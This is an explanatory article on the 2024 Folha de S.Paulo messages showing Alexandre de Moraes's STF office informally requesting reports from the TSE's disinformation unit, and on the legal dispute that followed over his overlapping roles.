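# The 2024 Folha messages on Alexandre de Moraes and the electoral court's reports

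## Two courts, one justice: how the posts came to overlap by 2022

Alexandre de Moraes is a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF). From August 2022 to June 2024 he also presided over the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises the country's elections. On 13 August 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo began publishing WhatsApp messages between his aides at the two courts. The messages showed his STF office informally asking the TSE's disinformation unit for reports on supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022. Moraes used some of those reports in criminal inquiries he was running at the STF. The dispute that followed was about powers he had acquired at both courts over the previous five years.

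### The two courts

The STF has eleven justices. It decides whether laws and official acts comply with the Constitution, and it tries the president, government ministers and members of Congress for crimes. Because it handles criminal cases, one of its justices, the rapporteur, may supervise an investigation from the beginning and issue search warrants and other orders. Normally the police investigate, the Prosecutor General's Office (PGR) decides whether to bring charges, and the court picks the rapporteur by lot.

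The TSE runs national elections and judges the disputes that arise from them. Under the Constitution, its seven members are three STF justices, two judges from the Superior Court of Justice (the highest court for non-constitutional matters) and two lawyers. The three justices keep their STF seats while serving on the TSE, and one of them always presides. Moraes joined the STF in March 2017, became a substitute member of the TSE the same year and became a full member in 2020.

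### The fake news inquiry

On 14 March 2019 Dias Toffoli, then president of the STF, signed an order opening Inquiry 4781, known in Brazil as the fake news inquiry. Neither the police nor the prosecutors had asked for it. Justice Gilmar Mendes reproduced the order in full in *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 572* (2020), his vote in the case that later tested the inquiry. The inquiry covered fraudulent news, false accusations, threats and insults affecting the honour and security of the court, its members and their families. Toffoli named Moraes to run it, without drawing lots. Five days later Moraes set out the scope in more detail, adding leaks of confidential documents and schemes to finance and mass-distribute content on social networks in order to harm the independence of the judiciary.

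The court was then under heavy pressure. *Limites à liberdade de expressão* (Napolitano, Laurentiis and Stroppa, 2024) connects the inquiry's timing to a ruling due that month on whether corruption cases tied to electoral crimes belonged in the electoral courts. Prosecutors from the Car Wash anti-corruption operation and Bolsonaro's supporters online were campaigning against sending the cases there. Some of what the inquiry later examined was plainly criminal. Mendes listed an explosive device thrown at a justice's home, a threat to shoot a justice in the back, and a lawyer's Facebook post calling for the rape and murder of the justices' daughters.

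Toffoli relied on Article 43 of the court's internal rules as the legal basis. Under that article, when a crime occurs on the court's premises and involves a person subject to its jurisdiction, the president opens an inquiry or delegates the task to another justice. A further paragraph lets the president do the same "in other cases", or ask the competent authority to investigate. Toffoli applied the rule to Facebook posts written outside the court by arguing that STF justices have jurisdiction over the whole country, so the rule covers offences against them anywhere in it. Vitória (2021), in *A inconstitucionalidade do Inquérito n. 4.781 à luz de uma perspectiva democrática*, objected that this makes the words about premises meaningless. The objection looks strong against the article's first sentence but is weaker against the "other cases" paragraph, which Vitória did not quote, though that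 paragraph can also be read as covering only offences inside the building by people outside the court's jurisdiction.

Rede Sustentabilidade, a political party, challenged the order nine days after Toffoli signed it. The PGR changed its position more than once while the case was pending. According to Mendes, it first called the inquiry unconstitutional, then said it could go on, then asked for its suspension after Moraes ordered searches, and finally asked the court to narrow it by interpretation.

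The full court ruled on 18 June 2020 and upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one. Crusoé's *10x1* lists the majority, and Moraes, whose own inquiry was at stake, is in it. Edson Fachin, the rapporteur of the challenge, wrote the leading vote, and the court attached four limits to the result:

- The Public Prosecutor's Office must follow the inquiry.
- Defence lawyers must have the access to evidence that the STF's Binding Precedent 14 guarantees.
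- The inquiry may cover only statements that pose a real risk to the independence of the judiciary, through threats to the justices and their families, and that attack the branches of government, the rule of law and democracy.
- It must leave out journalism, and also personal posts and shares, anonymous or not, unless they form part of schemes for financing and mass distribution on social networks.

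Marco Aurélio Mello was the only dissenter. He argued that the STF could not open an investigation on its own initiative, so no limits could make the inquiry valid.

How firmly the ruling settled the validity of Article 43 is debatable. Luís Roberto Barroso, another justice, had proposed during the debate that the vote state the limits as explicit conditions, without formally reinterpreting the article, and Fachin agreed. Moraes had said that he saw no other reading of the article. Nascimento, a federal prosecutor and critic of the inquiry, nonetheless concluded in *A decisão de constitucionalidade do Inquérito n. 4781-STF e seus reflexos* (2020) that the judgment had validated the article along with the inquiry and closed the question. Bolsonaro's government lawyers took the opposite view, arguing in the Advocacia-Geral da União's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental* (2021)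 that nobody had put Article 43 itself before the court in 2020.

That filing also lists what Moraes had done with the inquiry by then. He had ordered the removal of a news report that mentioned a justice, authorised a search against a former Prosecutor General over remarks to the press, suspended tax auditors accused of looking into justices' finances, and had a member of Congress arrested over attacks on the court. The lawyers said that he had sometimes granted such measures without hearing the PGR, or against its advice. The lawyers had an interest in the matter, since Bolsonaro had become a suspect in the inquiry that August, but the decisions they listed are dated and easy to check. Rêgo and Oliveira, in *Democracia defensiva no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2023), read the same inquiry more favourably, as the beginning of case law on how a democracy may defend itself.

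### A letter from Moraes to Moraes

Bolsonaro became a suspect because of a referral from the TSE. In mid-2021 he was attacking the electronic voting machines, and on 4 August Moraes accepted a TSE request to investigate him for it. The TSE sent another request five days later. In *Ofício GAB-SPR nº 2931/2021*, Barroso, Fachin and colleagues (2021) reported that Bolsonaro had published parts of a confidential police inquiry on social media. They asked for an investigation and a court order removing the posts, and pointed to a possible connection with the fake news inquiry.

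All seven members of the TSE signed the document. Alexandre de Moraes signed last, at 16:37, and was also its addressee, as rapporteur at the STF. He ordered the investigation on 12 August.

The double role had therefore existed for a year before Moraes presided over the TSE. The letter has a number, a date, a stated legal ground and seven signatures, and a defence lawyer could later find it in the file and contest it. It is the natural comparison for the WhatsApp requests.

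In July 2021, Moraes opened a second inquiry, known as the digital militias inquiry, into organised online groups accused of attacking democratic institutions. It is usually numbered 4874, as in the heading of a petition that the political party PDT (2025) filed over Meta's decision to end fact-checking. However, press reports of a statement by Moraes in August 2024 give the number as 4878.

### The disinformation unit

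Meanwhile, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) had been developing its own response to false claims about elections. Its *Portaria TSE nº 663 de 30 de agosto de 2019* (2019) started a programme aimed at the 2020 municipal elections, and an order of August 2021 made it permanent. The court's special advisory office for countering disinformation (AEED, in its Portuguese initials) grew out of this work. Eduardo Tagliaferro headed the office until May 2023.

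Accounts of the AEED's creation differ somewhat. Democracia Socialista's *Ataques à democracia e à votação eletrônica são retomados pela extrema direita*, from a left-wing political group, dates it to 2022 and gives its purpose as stronger monitoring. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news site, credited an order of 30 March 2022. But that order, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria TSE nº 318 de 30 de março de 2022*, creates a national network of volunteers to defend the credibility of the electoral authorities, and it mentions the AEED as an existing office. It makes the AEED responsible for guiding the network, supplying it with information material and helping to train its members. The network's executive committee must report regularly to the AEED.

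This is mostly public-relations work, very different from compiling dossiers on named people for a criminal inquiry. But the wider programme went further. In its own report, the Justiça Eleitoral (the electoral courts) divides the programme's work into informing the public, training people, and "responding", which means identifying and containing disinformation. The reports at issue in the 2024 messages, on particular people and their posts, fall under "responding" if they were part of the programme at all.

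The TSE was also looking at some of the same people as the STF. Early in 2022 Fachin, by then president of the TSE, gave a commission that tracked hacking attacks the added task of monitoring the mass spread of false information. Crusoé's *TSE inclui combate a fake news entre atribuições de comissão* (2022) reported that he justified the change by citing the activity of groups under investigation in the fake news inquiry.

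### Police power and its limits

Unlike ordinary judges, electoral judges in Brazil may act against irregular campaigning without waiting for anyone to sue, for instance by ordering an illegal poster taken down. Lawyers call this police power. A judge who uses it acts as an administrator but remains a judge in every other respect.

Police power in elections is based on Article 41 of the Elections Law, Law 9.504 of 1997. *A relevância política e democrática do poder de polícia nas eleições* quotes a rule based on that article. The rule gives the power to electoral judges and to judges designated by the regional electoral courts. It limits them to the steps "necessary to inhibit illegal practices" and forbids prior censorship of programmes and journalism, including online. If the conduct could also lead to a penalty, the judge must inform the Public Prosecutor's Office. Under the TSE's Precedent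 18, an electoral judge using police power may not open a case on his or her own initiative to fine someone for unlawful campaign advertising.

In October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election, the TSE expanded its own powers over online content with Resolution 23.714. The resolution banned sharing claims about the electoral process that are known to be untrue or are seriously out of context. It also let the court's president, by then Moraes, extend an existing removal decision to other posts with the same content without a new request from a party. The Prosecutor General asked the STF to suspend the resolution. Fachin (2022), as rapporteur, voted on 25 October to leave it in force, finding neither a plausible case against it nor exceptional urgency.

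The resolution is about removing content. Moraes and his critics later disagreed over whether police power also covers gathering material on individuals for a criminal inquiry at another court.

### The accusatory system

Under the accusatory system, different authorities accuse, defend and judge, and the judge waits for the parties to bring the case and the evidence. Under the inquisitorial system, one judge does all of it. Brazilian lawyers find the accusatory principle in Article 129 of the 1988 Constitution, which gives prosecutors alone the power to bring public criminal charges. The principle is partly psychological in its reasoning, since a judge who has chosen which leads to follow already has a theory of the case before the defence speaks.

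In 2020, defenders of the fake news inquiry replied that an inquiry only collects information, and that the justice who runs it need not be the one who later tries the accused. Fachin's vote tended to support this view, since it required Moraes to send the results to whichever prosecutor had jurisdiction. Nascimento disagreed, arguing that the whole judiciary must be impartial from the investigation onwards, so changing the judge at trial comes too late.

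Congress wrote the principle into ordinary law in December 2019, as Article 3-A of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Under it, criminal procedure has an accusatory structure, and judges may not take the initiative during an investigation or do the prosecution's work of producing evidence. Luiz Fux, an STF justice, suspended the article in January 2020, before it could take effect, and it stayed suspended until the full court ruled in August 2023. The court upheld Article 3-A but allowed judges, on specific points and within the limits of the law, to order additional steps to resolve a doubt that matters to the verdict. Anyone invoking the accusatory system against Moraes during the 2022 election therefore had to rely on the Constitution and the STF's earlier decisions.

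### August 2022 to January 2023

Moraes became president of the TSE on 16 August 2022, weeks before the first round of voting, and remained rapporteur of both STF inquiries. The disinformation unit now answered to a president who, as an STF justice, could also order searches, freeze accounts and send people to prison.

Bolsonaro narrowly lost the run-off of 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Highway police roadblocks delayed voters in the north-east that day. Bolsonaro's supporters then camped outside army barracks to demand a military intervention, and in December some of them planted a bomb near Brasília's airport. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF building. Moraes, who was still president of the TSE, responded as an STF rapporteur by ordering arrests and suspending the Federal District's governor.

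## What the messages published in August 2024 show

Folha published its first article on 13 August 2024, nineteen months after the attack on the STF building. It was written by Folha reporter Fábio Serapião and Glenn Greenwald, an American journalist who has lived in Brazil for about twenty years. Greenwald was not an ally of Bolsonaro. He had earlier published leaked messages from the Car Wash operation, and these helped Lula overturn his convictions. The newspaper Correio da Manhã reprinted the article the next day.

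### The archive and its source

Folha had more than 6 gigabytes of messages and files that Moraes's aides exchanged on WhatsApp between August 2022, during the election campaign, and May 2023. Most of the informal requests went from Airton Vieira to Eduardo Tagliaferro. Vieira was Moraes's closest aide at the STF and his instructing judge (a judge seconded to a justice's office to help run cases). Tagliaferro, a forensic expert, headed the TSE's disinformation unit. The archive ends in the month he lost that job. Police arrested him on suspicion of domestic violence on 9 May 2023, and the TSE dismissed him the same day, according to Correio Braziliense (2024).

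Folha said it got the material from people with access to data from a phone that held the messages, not through hacking or illegal interception. Congresso em Foco repeated that wording the same day. The wording leaves open whose phone it was and whether the owner had let anyone copy the data. Greenwald later told the Senate that he and Folha published what they could confirm and thought was in the public interest, so readers have seen a selection of the messages.

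The dispute since then has been more about what the messages mean than whether they are real. Moraes's office replied that every procedure was official, regular and documented in the STF's files, with the PGR's full participation. In the passages that Brasil de Fato quoted, the office defended the requests and did not call the messages false. Tagliaferro told Folha that he would not comment, but added that he had carried out all the orders he received, without saying whose they were, and did not recall doing anything illegal.

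### From a WhatsApp request to a court order

Serapião and Greenwald counted at least twenty cases in which Moraes's STF office unofficially asked the TSE for a report. Their example was Rodrigo Constantino, a journalist who supports Bolsonaro. They found two requests to monitor and report on his posts. In one, the judge in Moraes's STF office asks Tagliaferro whether he can talk. Tagliaferro says yes and guesses that the request is about Constantino.

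After a request, Tagliaferro's unit collected posts and wrote a report, but the STF office did not always accept it. A column by Folha's Bruno Boghossian, included in the federal appeals court TRF1's press digest *Clipping* (2024), describes an aide passing on an order to change a report that the TSE was supposed to have produced on its own initiative. The aide explained that Moraes had got an idea into his head, and that when this happens "it's a tragedy". Other messages described Moraes as angry at delays. According to one aide, he asked, "Do you want me to write the report?"

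The TSE then sent the report to the STF for the fake news inquiry. Moraes, as rapporteur, used at least some of these reports to justify measures against Bolsonaro's supporters. Folha listed cancelled passports, blocked social media accounts and summonses for questioning by the Federal Police. It did not claim that all twenty requests led to such measures.

In the cases Folha saw, none of the unit's reports stated officially that Moraes or his STF office had asked for them. Some said they were produced "by order" of an auxiliary judge at the TSE, and others cited an anonymous complaint. This labelling is the most important finding for the later legal dispute.

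The TSE's August 2021 letter to the STF about Bolsonaro had shown openly who was asking whom. In 2022 the TSE still sent the STF some paperwork. In one message, Vieira asks for a report and an official letter, "as usual". But the reports did not mention the STF's requests to the TSE. A defence lawyer reading one would conclude that the TSE had noticed some posts and passed them on, and would have no way of knowing that the STF office had picked the person first.

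However, Folha could check only the reports it had. The inquiry was secret, and a record of the request could exist elsewhere in its files, as Moraes's office maintained.

### The aides' worry about the route

Folha published more of the messages on the morning of 14 August, according to an Agência Brasil text in The Brasilians' *Understand the Accusation Against Alexandre de Moraes' Actions, Supreme Court Minister*. By the next day, Folha had reported that the aides themselves had worried about the arrangement. Vieira said in an audio message that it would look "very blatant" if anyone formally questioned it, and that people would ask how an STF instructing judge could send a request to someone at the TSE who simply obeyed and sent back a report.

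Folha's editorial of 15 August, in TRF1's *Clipping*, adds that Vieira suggested changing the practice so that it would not look that way. A report marked "by order" of a TSE judge does not raise the awkward question. Vieira did not say the reports were illegal, and an official can worry about appearances while believing the work is lawful. Still, he was considering how to make the STF's role less visible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything was documented.

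The early articles also covered a request about politicians. According to Revista Oeste's *The Truth Has Surfaced*, an aide asked for a social media search for false news and insults to justices, "for fining purposes". The list in the request named nine federal deputies, including Carla Zambelli, Bia Kicis and Eduardo Bolsonaro, one of the president's sons. One message ended with a warning that Moraes was in a hurry. Revista Oeste mentions no resulting fine.

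### The request about Revista Oeste

Revista Oeste is a right-wing magazine and was a target, so it has an interest in how readers interpret the messages. On 6 December 2022, five weeks after Bolsonaro's defeat, Vieira sent Tagliaferro a post in which the jurist Ives Gandra Martins said he admired the magazine. Tagliaferro thought he had already dealt with Oeste but agreed to look again. Vieira wanted a list of "coup-mongering magazines" so that they would lose their advertising income on social media, and Tagliaferro joked that none would be left on the internet.

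The next day Tagliaferro reported that he had found only journalistic articles, which "weren't saying anything" (the magazine's English translation of his message), and asked what to put in the report. Vieira told him to use his creativity and find a harsher opinion. He added that Moraes thought the magazine was going too far, judging by what Moraes had sent. Tagliaferro replied that he would find a way.

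Among the published messages, this exchange is the strongest evidence against the idea that the unit simply described what it found. Tagliaferro had looked and found nothing, and Vieira told him to produce something anyway. Both men were joking, which may have softened the instruction, but Tagliaferro accepted it. The full STF had ruled in June 2020 that the fake news inquiry must leave out journalism. Neither man names the inquiry the report was for, but if it was the fake news inquiry, Tagliaferro had just told Vieira that the material fell outside its limits.

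In January 2023 Google told Revista Oeste that its YouTube channel could no longer earn money, and the restriction lasted fifteen months. Revista Oeste attributes this to Vieira's request. The timing fits, but the link is unclear because the magazine cites no court order or message from Moraes's office to Google, and YouTube also removes advertising under its own rules.

### A background check for Moraes's home

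On 16 August Folha reported a request unrelated to elections or disinformation. Wellington Macedo, a police officer assigned to Moraes's office, asked Tagliaferro to look up the criminal record of a man who was going to do building work at Moraes's flat. Tagliaferro ran the search in the database of the São Paulo civil police. According to Revista Oeste, he said that an officer he trusted had helped him informally. Crusoé's *Vaza Toga* summarises Folha's article and takes its title from the leak's nickname in Brazil ("toga" means a judge's robe).

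Moraes had reason to worry about his safety, as the threats in the fake news inquiry show. But the STF's own security service is responsible for protecting its justices, as Jonathan Mariano, a federal government lawyer who was then planning to run for city council, told Crusoé. Rafael Paiva, a professor of criminal law, told the magazine that the officer who supplied the data might have broken the law on official secrecy. Neither account reports what the search found. It is also unclear whether Moraes knew where Macedo had sent the request.

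### The protesters in New York

The article of 20 August, which TRF1's *Clipping* reprints in full, gives the dates and times of a sequence of requests. On 14 and 15 November 2022, two weeks after the run-off, Moraes and four other STF justices attended a private conference in New York. Bolsonaro's supporters harassed and insulted them outside hotels and restaurants.

The requests began before Moraes had left Brazil:

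- **11 November.** Marco Antônio Vargas, an auxiliary judge in Moraes's office at the TSE, asked Tagliaferro for a report on the planned protest. Folha says that Moraes had contacted Vargas first. Tagliaferro sent a draft at about 9 p.m. It listed calls for people to travel to New York, along with anonymous threats against Moraes that Tagliaferro thought his bodyguards should know about.
- **12 November.** Vieira sent more posts and asked who was behind them. Some gave the address of the conference, which the organisers had published themselves, and the name of the justices' hotel. Tagliaferro could not identify everyone, so Vieira asked for a simple report saying so, and mentioned blocking by the STF.
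- **13 November.** Vieira forwarded a post with Justice Barroso's photograph and the hotel's address. Tagliaferro objected that it mentioned neither the voting machines nor the election, only the STF. Vieira told him not to worry, because Moraes had signed an STF decision overnight.
- **14 November.** Vieira asked for reports on Filipe Sabará, a Bolsonaro supporter who later held posts in the São Paulo state government, and on a businessman who was livestreaming the protest. He then added the gospel singer Davi Sacer, who had reposted messages encouraging the protesters. That evening he asked for separate reports on Zambelli and on Allan dos Santos, a pro-Bolsonaro blogger living in the United States as a fugitive from Brazilian justice.

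The first report has a plausible security purpose, since it described threats to a justice who was about to travel. The later requests are harder to explain as security measures. Vieira said he wanted the reports on the businessman and Sacer to block their accounts. Because Tagliaferro was still recording the livestream as evidence, he advised waiting before blocking the businessman.

In the messages of 13 November, Vieira also explained why he used the TSE. The posts were still online because he had sent Moraes's decision to a Federal Police officer in the middle of the night and the officer had not seen it. Vieira wrote that this was why they had thought of using the TSE, which was faster. Tagliaferro, who had to write the report, answered that he would only need to know what legal grounds the TSE should give. Vieira was choosing between courts for convenience, and Tagliaferro could not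 see how the report fell within the TSE's remit.

On 14 November, after Tagliaferro sent a picture containing the businessman's personal data, Vargas asked his colleagues not to pass it on because it showed that the data came from the TSE. Vieira said he had sent only the biographical details. The reports Folha examined left out the STF's request, but in this case Vargas wanted to hide the TSE's part.

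Tagliaferro also argued against pursuing Sacer, who was so well known that a block might anger religious voters. Vieira answered that they should go ahead, and that the name had come from Moraes and later also from a deputy called Frota. The article does not report whether anyone blocked Sacer's account. Moraes's office gave Folha the same statement as the week before.

Another article in the series that mentioned Allan dos Santos described irritation in Moraes's office with Interpol and the US government. Greenwald later said that Interpol had refused to put dos Santos on its wanted list because it regarded the case as persecution for his opinions.

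### Rewritten reports and the dispute with X

By 22 August, Folha had published messages about rewriting reports, including on Eduardo Bolsonaro. In a columnist's summary, Correio Braziliense described the messages as showing Moraes directing his subordinates to rewrite reports connected with the attack of 8 January 2023, but did not quote him.

The article of 4 September does quote him. *Experts Praise X Policies Behind Moraes's Ban Ruling in Brazil*, published by Gazeta do Povo, a newspaper critical of Moraes, recounts it. In March 2023 the TSE asked the social network X to remove a post that accused Moraes and Lula of crimes against humanity over the treatment of the 8 January prisoners. X refused. Frederico Alvim, who worked in the disinformation unit, explained to Vargas that the election period was over and that X now removed false claims only when they posed a concrete danger, for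 example by calling for violence.

Moraes reportedly responded that they should get tough with the company. He told his aides to write reports on these cases and send them to the fake news inquiry, and said he would then order removal under threat of fines. Here he describes the same steps as in 2022 in his own words, and he planned the court order before anyone had written the reports. His response also shows why the STF was useful to him, since the company had refused the TSE's request but an STF order would carry a penalty. Gazeta do Povo does not say whether he issued the order.

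### Greenwald's testimony in the Senate

Greenwald answered questions about the material before the Senate's public security committee on 30 April 2025 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). The audience was friendly to his case, with Flávio Bolsonaro, another of the former president's sons, chairing the session. The committee had also invited Moraes, Vieira, Vargas and Tagliaferro, but none came, so nobody who had taken part in the conversations could answer him. Tagliaferro did not appear before the Senate until that September, according to a later Senado Federal transcript.

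Greenwald said that he and Folha had published about fifteen articles in the first three weeks and two or three more over the next two months. He thought that at that pace some important disclosures had gone almost unnoticed. He argued that the aides knew all along that the system was wrong. He said that when Moraes wanted a harsher version of a report the TSE had already sent formally, they discussed altering the document so that the new version would pass for the first. He gave no date or name for that exchange. Tagliaferro later made his own accusation about a backdated report, and Moraes replied, in Itabira Online, that the office had followed the normal procedure.

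Homero Marchese, then a state deputy in Paraná, had promoted the protest online. Greenwald also said that the New York requests led Moraes to block Marchese's accounts on several platforms, including Instagram for six months, without involving the PGR or taking the case to the full court. If that is right, it contradicts the statement from Moraes's office that the PGR had taken part in everything.

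His account of New York is unreliable in other details, though. He placed the conference in February 2023 and said that Marchese was the only person the TSE had identified, while Folha reported that Tagliaferro identified the businessman. He also told the senators that Moraes had ignored the TSE's doubts about its own authority. In the published messages, Tagliaferro raised those doubts with Vieira, and nothing shows that they reached Moraes. The dated messages are better evidence where the testimony and the articles differ.

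### How much comes from Moraes himself

Most of what the articles say about Moraes comes from his aides. Vieira told Tagliaferro that Moraes had chosen Sacer, had sent the material on Revista Oeste, and for the moment wanted reports only on Zambelli and Allan dos Santos. An aide can use his boss's name to get a colleague to hurry, so no single message proves much. But the messages come from different months and concern different people, and the aides were writing privately. Together with the March 2023 instruction about X, they make it likely that Moraes knew about the requests and chose at least some of the targets.

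Folha went further when it described the TSE unit as an investigative arm of Moraes's STF office. That interpretation fairly describes how the work flowed in the cases Folha published, but twenty or so requests over nine months cannot show how much of the unit's time they took up. Folha's editorial of 15 August said that Moraes's good faith was not in question.

On the same day, Folha columnist Thiago Amparo noted that the first articles had not settled whether the STF office had influenced what the reports said. The exchange about Revista Oeste shows Vieira trying to do so, but the finished report would be needed to show that he succeeded. The same is true of the other rewritten documents. The published messages also do not show whether Moraes knew that the reports named a TSE judge or an anonymous complaint as their origin.

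## Moraes's defence and the argument over separate roles

Moraes's office answered Folha's first article on the day it came out, 13 August 2024. Valor Econômico printed the whole statement, which TRF1 reproduced in its press digest. The office said that during the fake news and digital militias inquiries it had sent orders and requests to many public bodies, including the TSE. It argued that the TSE's police power covers reports on disinformation, electoral hate speech, attempted coups and attacks on democratic institutions. It said the reports simply described illegal posts, and that several had gone into the inquiries and then to the Federal Police for further work, always with the PGR's knowledge.

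The next day, Barroso, by then the STF's president, opened the court's session by defending Moraes, who then spoke himself. According to Brasil de Fato, Moraes said none of the articles worried him. The two men gave several reasons that the office had not given, some stronger than others.

### Writing to himself

Moraes said that as president of the TSE he had the legal power to order reports, so it would have been "schizophrenic" to send himself official letters asking for them. Barroso made the same point in remarks quoted in Correio Braziliense's *Sob duras críticas, Moraes recebe apoio no Supremo* (2024). He called the suspicions "fictitious storms".

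Several lawyers agreed. The constitutional lawyer Pedro Serrano told Valor Econômico that aides are an extension of their justice, so Vieira's messages amounted to Moraes speaking to his own subordinate. Brasil de Fato quoted the electoral law professor Fernando Neisser as writing that the law sets no particular form for using police power.

Thiago Amparo objected in his Folha column, reprinted by TRF1, that two offices remain separate even when one person holds both. A letter between courts also informs people other than its recipient, especially a defence lawyer who reads the file a year later.

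Moraes had once received a letter that he, Barroso and the rest of the TSE had signed, the request of August 2021. Formal correspondence between his two offices continued in 2022. When Vieira wanted a report on Rodrigo Constantino that November, he told Tagliaferro to email it with an official letter. The aides thought the replies needed paperwork, even though Moraes headed both offices.

The bigger difficulty for Moraes's defence is the origin given in the reports. If he could lawfully order a report as TSE president, his staff had no obvious legal reason to attribute it to an anonymous complaint. Neither he nor Barroso addressed this in their quoted remarks of 14 August.

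Just before midnight on 28 December 2022, Vieira told Tagliaferro that Moraes had just sent material for a report on Constantino and the broadcaster Paulo Figueiredo. Vieira added that the court was not sitting, so Moraes had time to keep looking. Four days later, Vieira sent Tagliaferro two confidential orders that Moraes had based on the report. According to Valor Econômico's summary of the Folha article in TRF1, Moraes treated the report as one the disinformation unit had produced spontaneously. He lifted the two men's bank secrecy and ordered their passports cancelled, their accounts blocked and both men questioned by police. An assistant may have drafted the orders, but they were Moraes's decisions. If Vieira described that night accurately, Moraes knew that the unit had not produced the report spontaneously.

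### What prosecutors and defendants could see

Barroso conceded that some requests had been informal. He said the court formalised the information as soon as it arrived, put it in the case files and showed it to prosecutors. Moraes added that defence lawyers knew about the material and that the full STF had upheld his decisions on appeal.

Several of the law professors whom Folha interviewed, whose comments are in TRF1, would have accepted this if the files supported it. Gustavo Sampaio saw no problem in the messages as long as the aides later recorded the procedures in the file. If they had not, he said, defendants could ask the court to annul the evidence. Raquel Scalcon thought that missing documentation could invalidate particular evidence but not the whole inquiry, since the reports were a small part of it. Marcelo Figueiredo saw nothing wrong in Moraes asking for a report, but insisted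 that the file must record who asked, how and when. Without that record, he thought, even the inquiry might be challenged.

Two other experts thought the requirements were less strict. Renato Ribeiro de Almeida, an electoral law specialist, said that no law requires an official letter for such requests. Ricardo Yamin, who teaches civil procedure, said it was enough that the evidence itself ended up in the inquiry.

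Barroso was describing what happened to the reports, but Figueiredo was asking about the requests for them, which the reports Folha saw did not mention. A defendant who knows that the judge's office requested a report can question the judge's impartiality, or ask what the office looked for and failed to find. Neisser argued that the defence can contest such material at a later trial, but it can hardly contest a request it doesn't know about. The omission also weakens Moraes's point about appeals, because his colleagues may not have known about the requests either. If the secret files did contain a record of the requests, citing it would have been a simple answer to Folha.

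Paulo Gonet, by then head of the PGR, also defended Moraes on 14 August, but he claimed less than Moraes's office, which had cited the PGR's "full participation". He said prosecutors had been given the opportunity to act wherever they had a role in Moraes's cases. Prosecutors can have the chance to comment on a report without knowing how it originated. When the aides exchanged the messages, Augusto Aras headed the PGR and Gonet was an electoral prosecutor at the TSE.

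### Public posts by people already under investigation

Moraes and Barroso both said that the reports concerned people already under investigation and used only public information. Moraes told the court that these people kept committing the same offences, including incitement to a coup and death threats. He also said, according to Congresso em Foco, that someone had to save the posts before their authors deleted them, and that nobody had done so in the 2018 elections, when the problem was new.

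The messages support the point about preservation, since Tagliaferro was recording the New York livestream as evidence. Copying public posts is also much less intrusive than a search. Neisser complained that the coverage made it sound as if the unit had kicked down doors. Eloísa Machado, a law professor at FGV in São Paulo, told Valor Econômico that collecting public posts was not a "fishing expedition", meaning a search for anything that might incriminate someone. Brazilian courts forbid such searches.

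It is less clear that every target was already a suspect. Allan dos Santos was a fugitive by then, so the description fits him. But on 12 November 2022 Vieira forwarded posts and asked who was behind them, so he could not have known that those people were all suspects, unless the accounts themselves were already under investigation. Folha mentioned no earlier investigation of the gospel singer Davi Sacer. Vieira also asked for a list of "coup-mongering magazines", which is a whole category. Barroso himself said, in a remark quoted by Brasil de Fato, that staff had followed posts to see whether there was conduct for the STF to investigate, which sounds at least partly like a search for new cases.

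The information was not always public either. Serrano warned that his view depended on Tagliaferro having used only public data, and that otherwise each case would have to be examined. On the day Valor Econômico printed Serrano's comment, Folha reported the search of a São Paulo police database for the man due to work on Moraes's flat. That search has no known link to an inquiry, so it does not taint any evidence, but it shows that Tagliaferro was willing to use non-public sources when Moraes's staff asked.

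### The Federal Police and the end of the election

Moraes told the court that he had two lawful ways to get this information, through the Federal Police or through the TSE. He said the Federal Police officers in charge of his inquiries faced an internal boycott. That is plausible, because the Federal Police was under Bolsonaro's government until the end of 2022 and the targets were Bolsonaro's supporters.

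Folha's Bruno Boghossian described a similar problem at the PGR, where Aras had shown little interest in pursuing Bolsonaro. Boghossian thought Moraes was partly to blame. Moraes had shelved a request to investigate Aras in August 2021 and, in Boghossian's view, then took over the role the PGR had left unfilled instead of trying to repair the institution.

The messages only partly fit the boycott explanation. In New York, Vieira turned to the TSE because a police officer had not seen an order sent in the middle of the night. The explanation is also much weaker after 1 January 2023, when Lula took office. Moraes asked for reports on posts that X had refused to remove in March of that year.

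The dates also matter for police power, which electoral judges have in order to protect elections. Barroso reminded critics of the unrest in November and December 2022, including an attack on the Federal Police headquarters on 12 December, the day the TSE certified the winners. There was a real danger of a coup, and one can also argue that an election is not over until certification.

That would cover the New York protest by date, though Tagliaferro himself doubted that one of the posts was related to the election. It would not cover the 28 December report on Constantino and Figueiredo or the instruction about X. Tânia Oliveira, of the Brazilian Association of Jurists for Democracy, defended the sharing of information, arguing that an electoral crime can also be an ordinary crime. Her argument works for false claims about the voting machines but is much harder to apply to insults outside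 a restaurant in New York. Nothing in the defence of 13 and 14 August applies to a background check on a builder.

Flávio Dino, another STF justice, said at a seminar on 14 August that he had searched since the previous evening for a rule that Moraes had broken and found none. Critics could point to the rule on police power itself, which does not mention gathering evidence for another court. Serrano's answer to that objection was that a justice who learns of an offence in one post must act on it in the other. This principle justifies the TSE in passing on what it has found, but it is a weaker justification for requests that started at the STF.

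### One justice choosing, gathering and deciding

Even if every request had been formally recorded, the objection would remain that an accusatory system separates investigating from judging. Moraes's office chose people to look into, another office under his control collected the material, and he then ruled on it. In its editorial of 15 August, Folha argued that a judge who picks his targets by informal orders and then punishes them violates basic civil liberties, even when the threat to democracy is real. It also regretted that Moraes's colleagues had defended him so quickly. Their support suggested that defendants' requests to annul evidence were unlikely to succeed.

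Barroso replied that a rapporteur always runs an STF inquiry, with the full court ratifying decisions when necessary, and that this rapporteur also happened to preside over the TSE. The jurists who defended Moraes in Valor Econômico considered the matter settled since 2020, when the STF upheld the fake news inquiry. But that ruling was about whether the STF could open and run the inquiry, and nobody had asked the court whether the rapporteur could also use TSE staff to supply the inquiry with material.

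Serrano argued that an investigation does not yet have two sides for the judge to treat equally. This correctly describes Brazilian procedure, but Moraes had already imposed severe measures on Constantino and Figueiredo at that stage.

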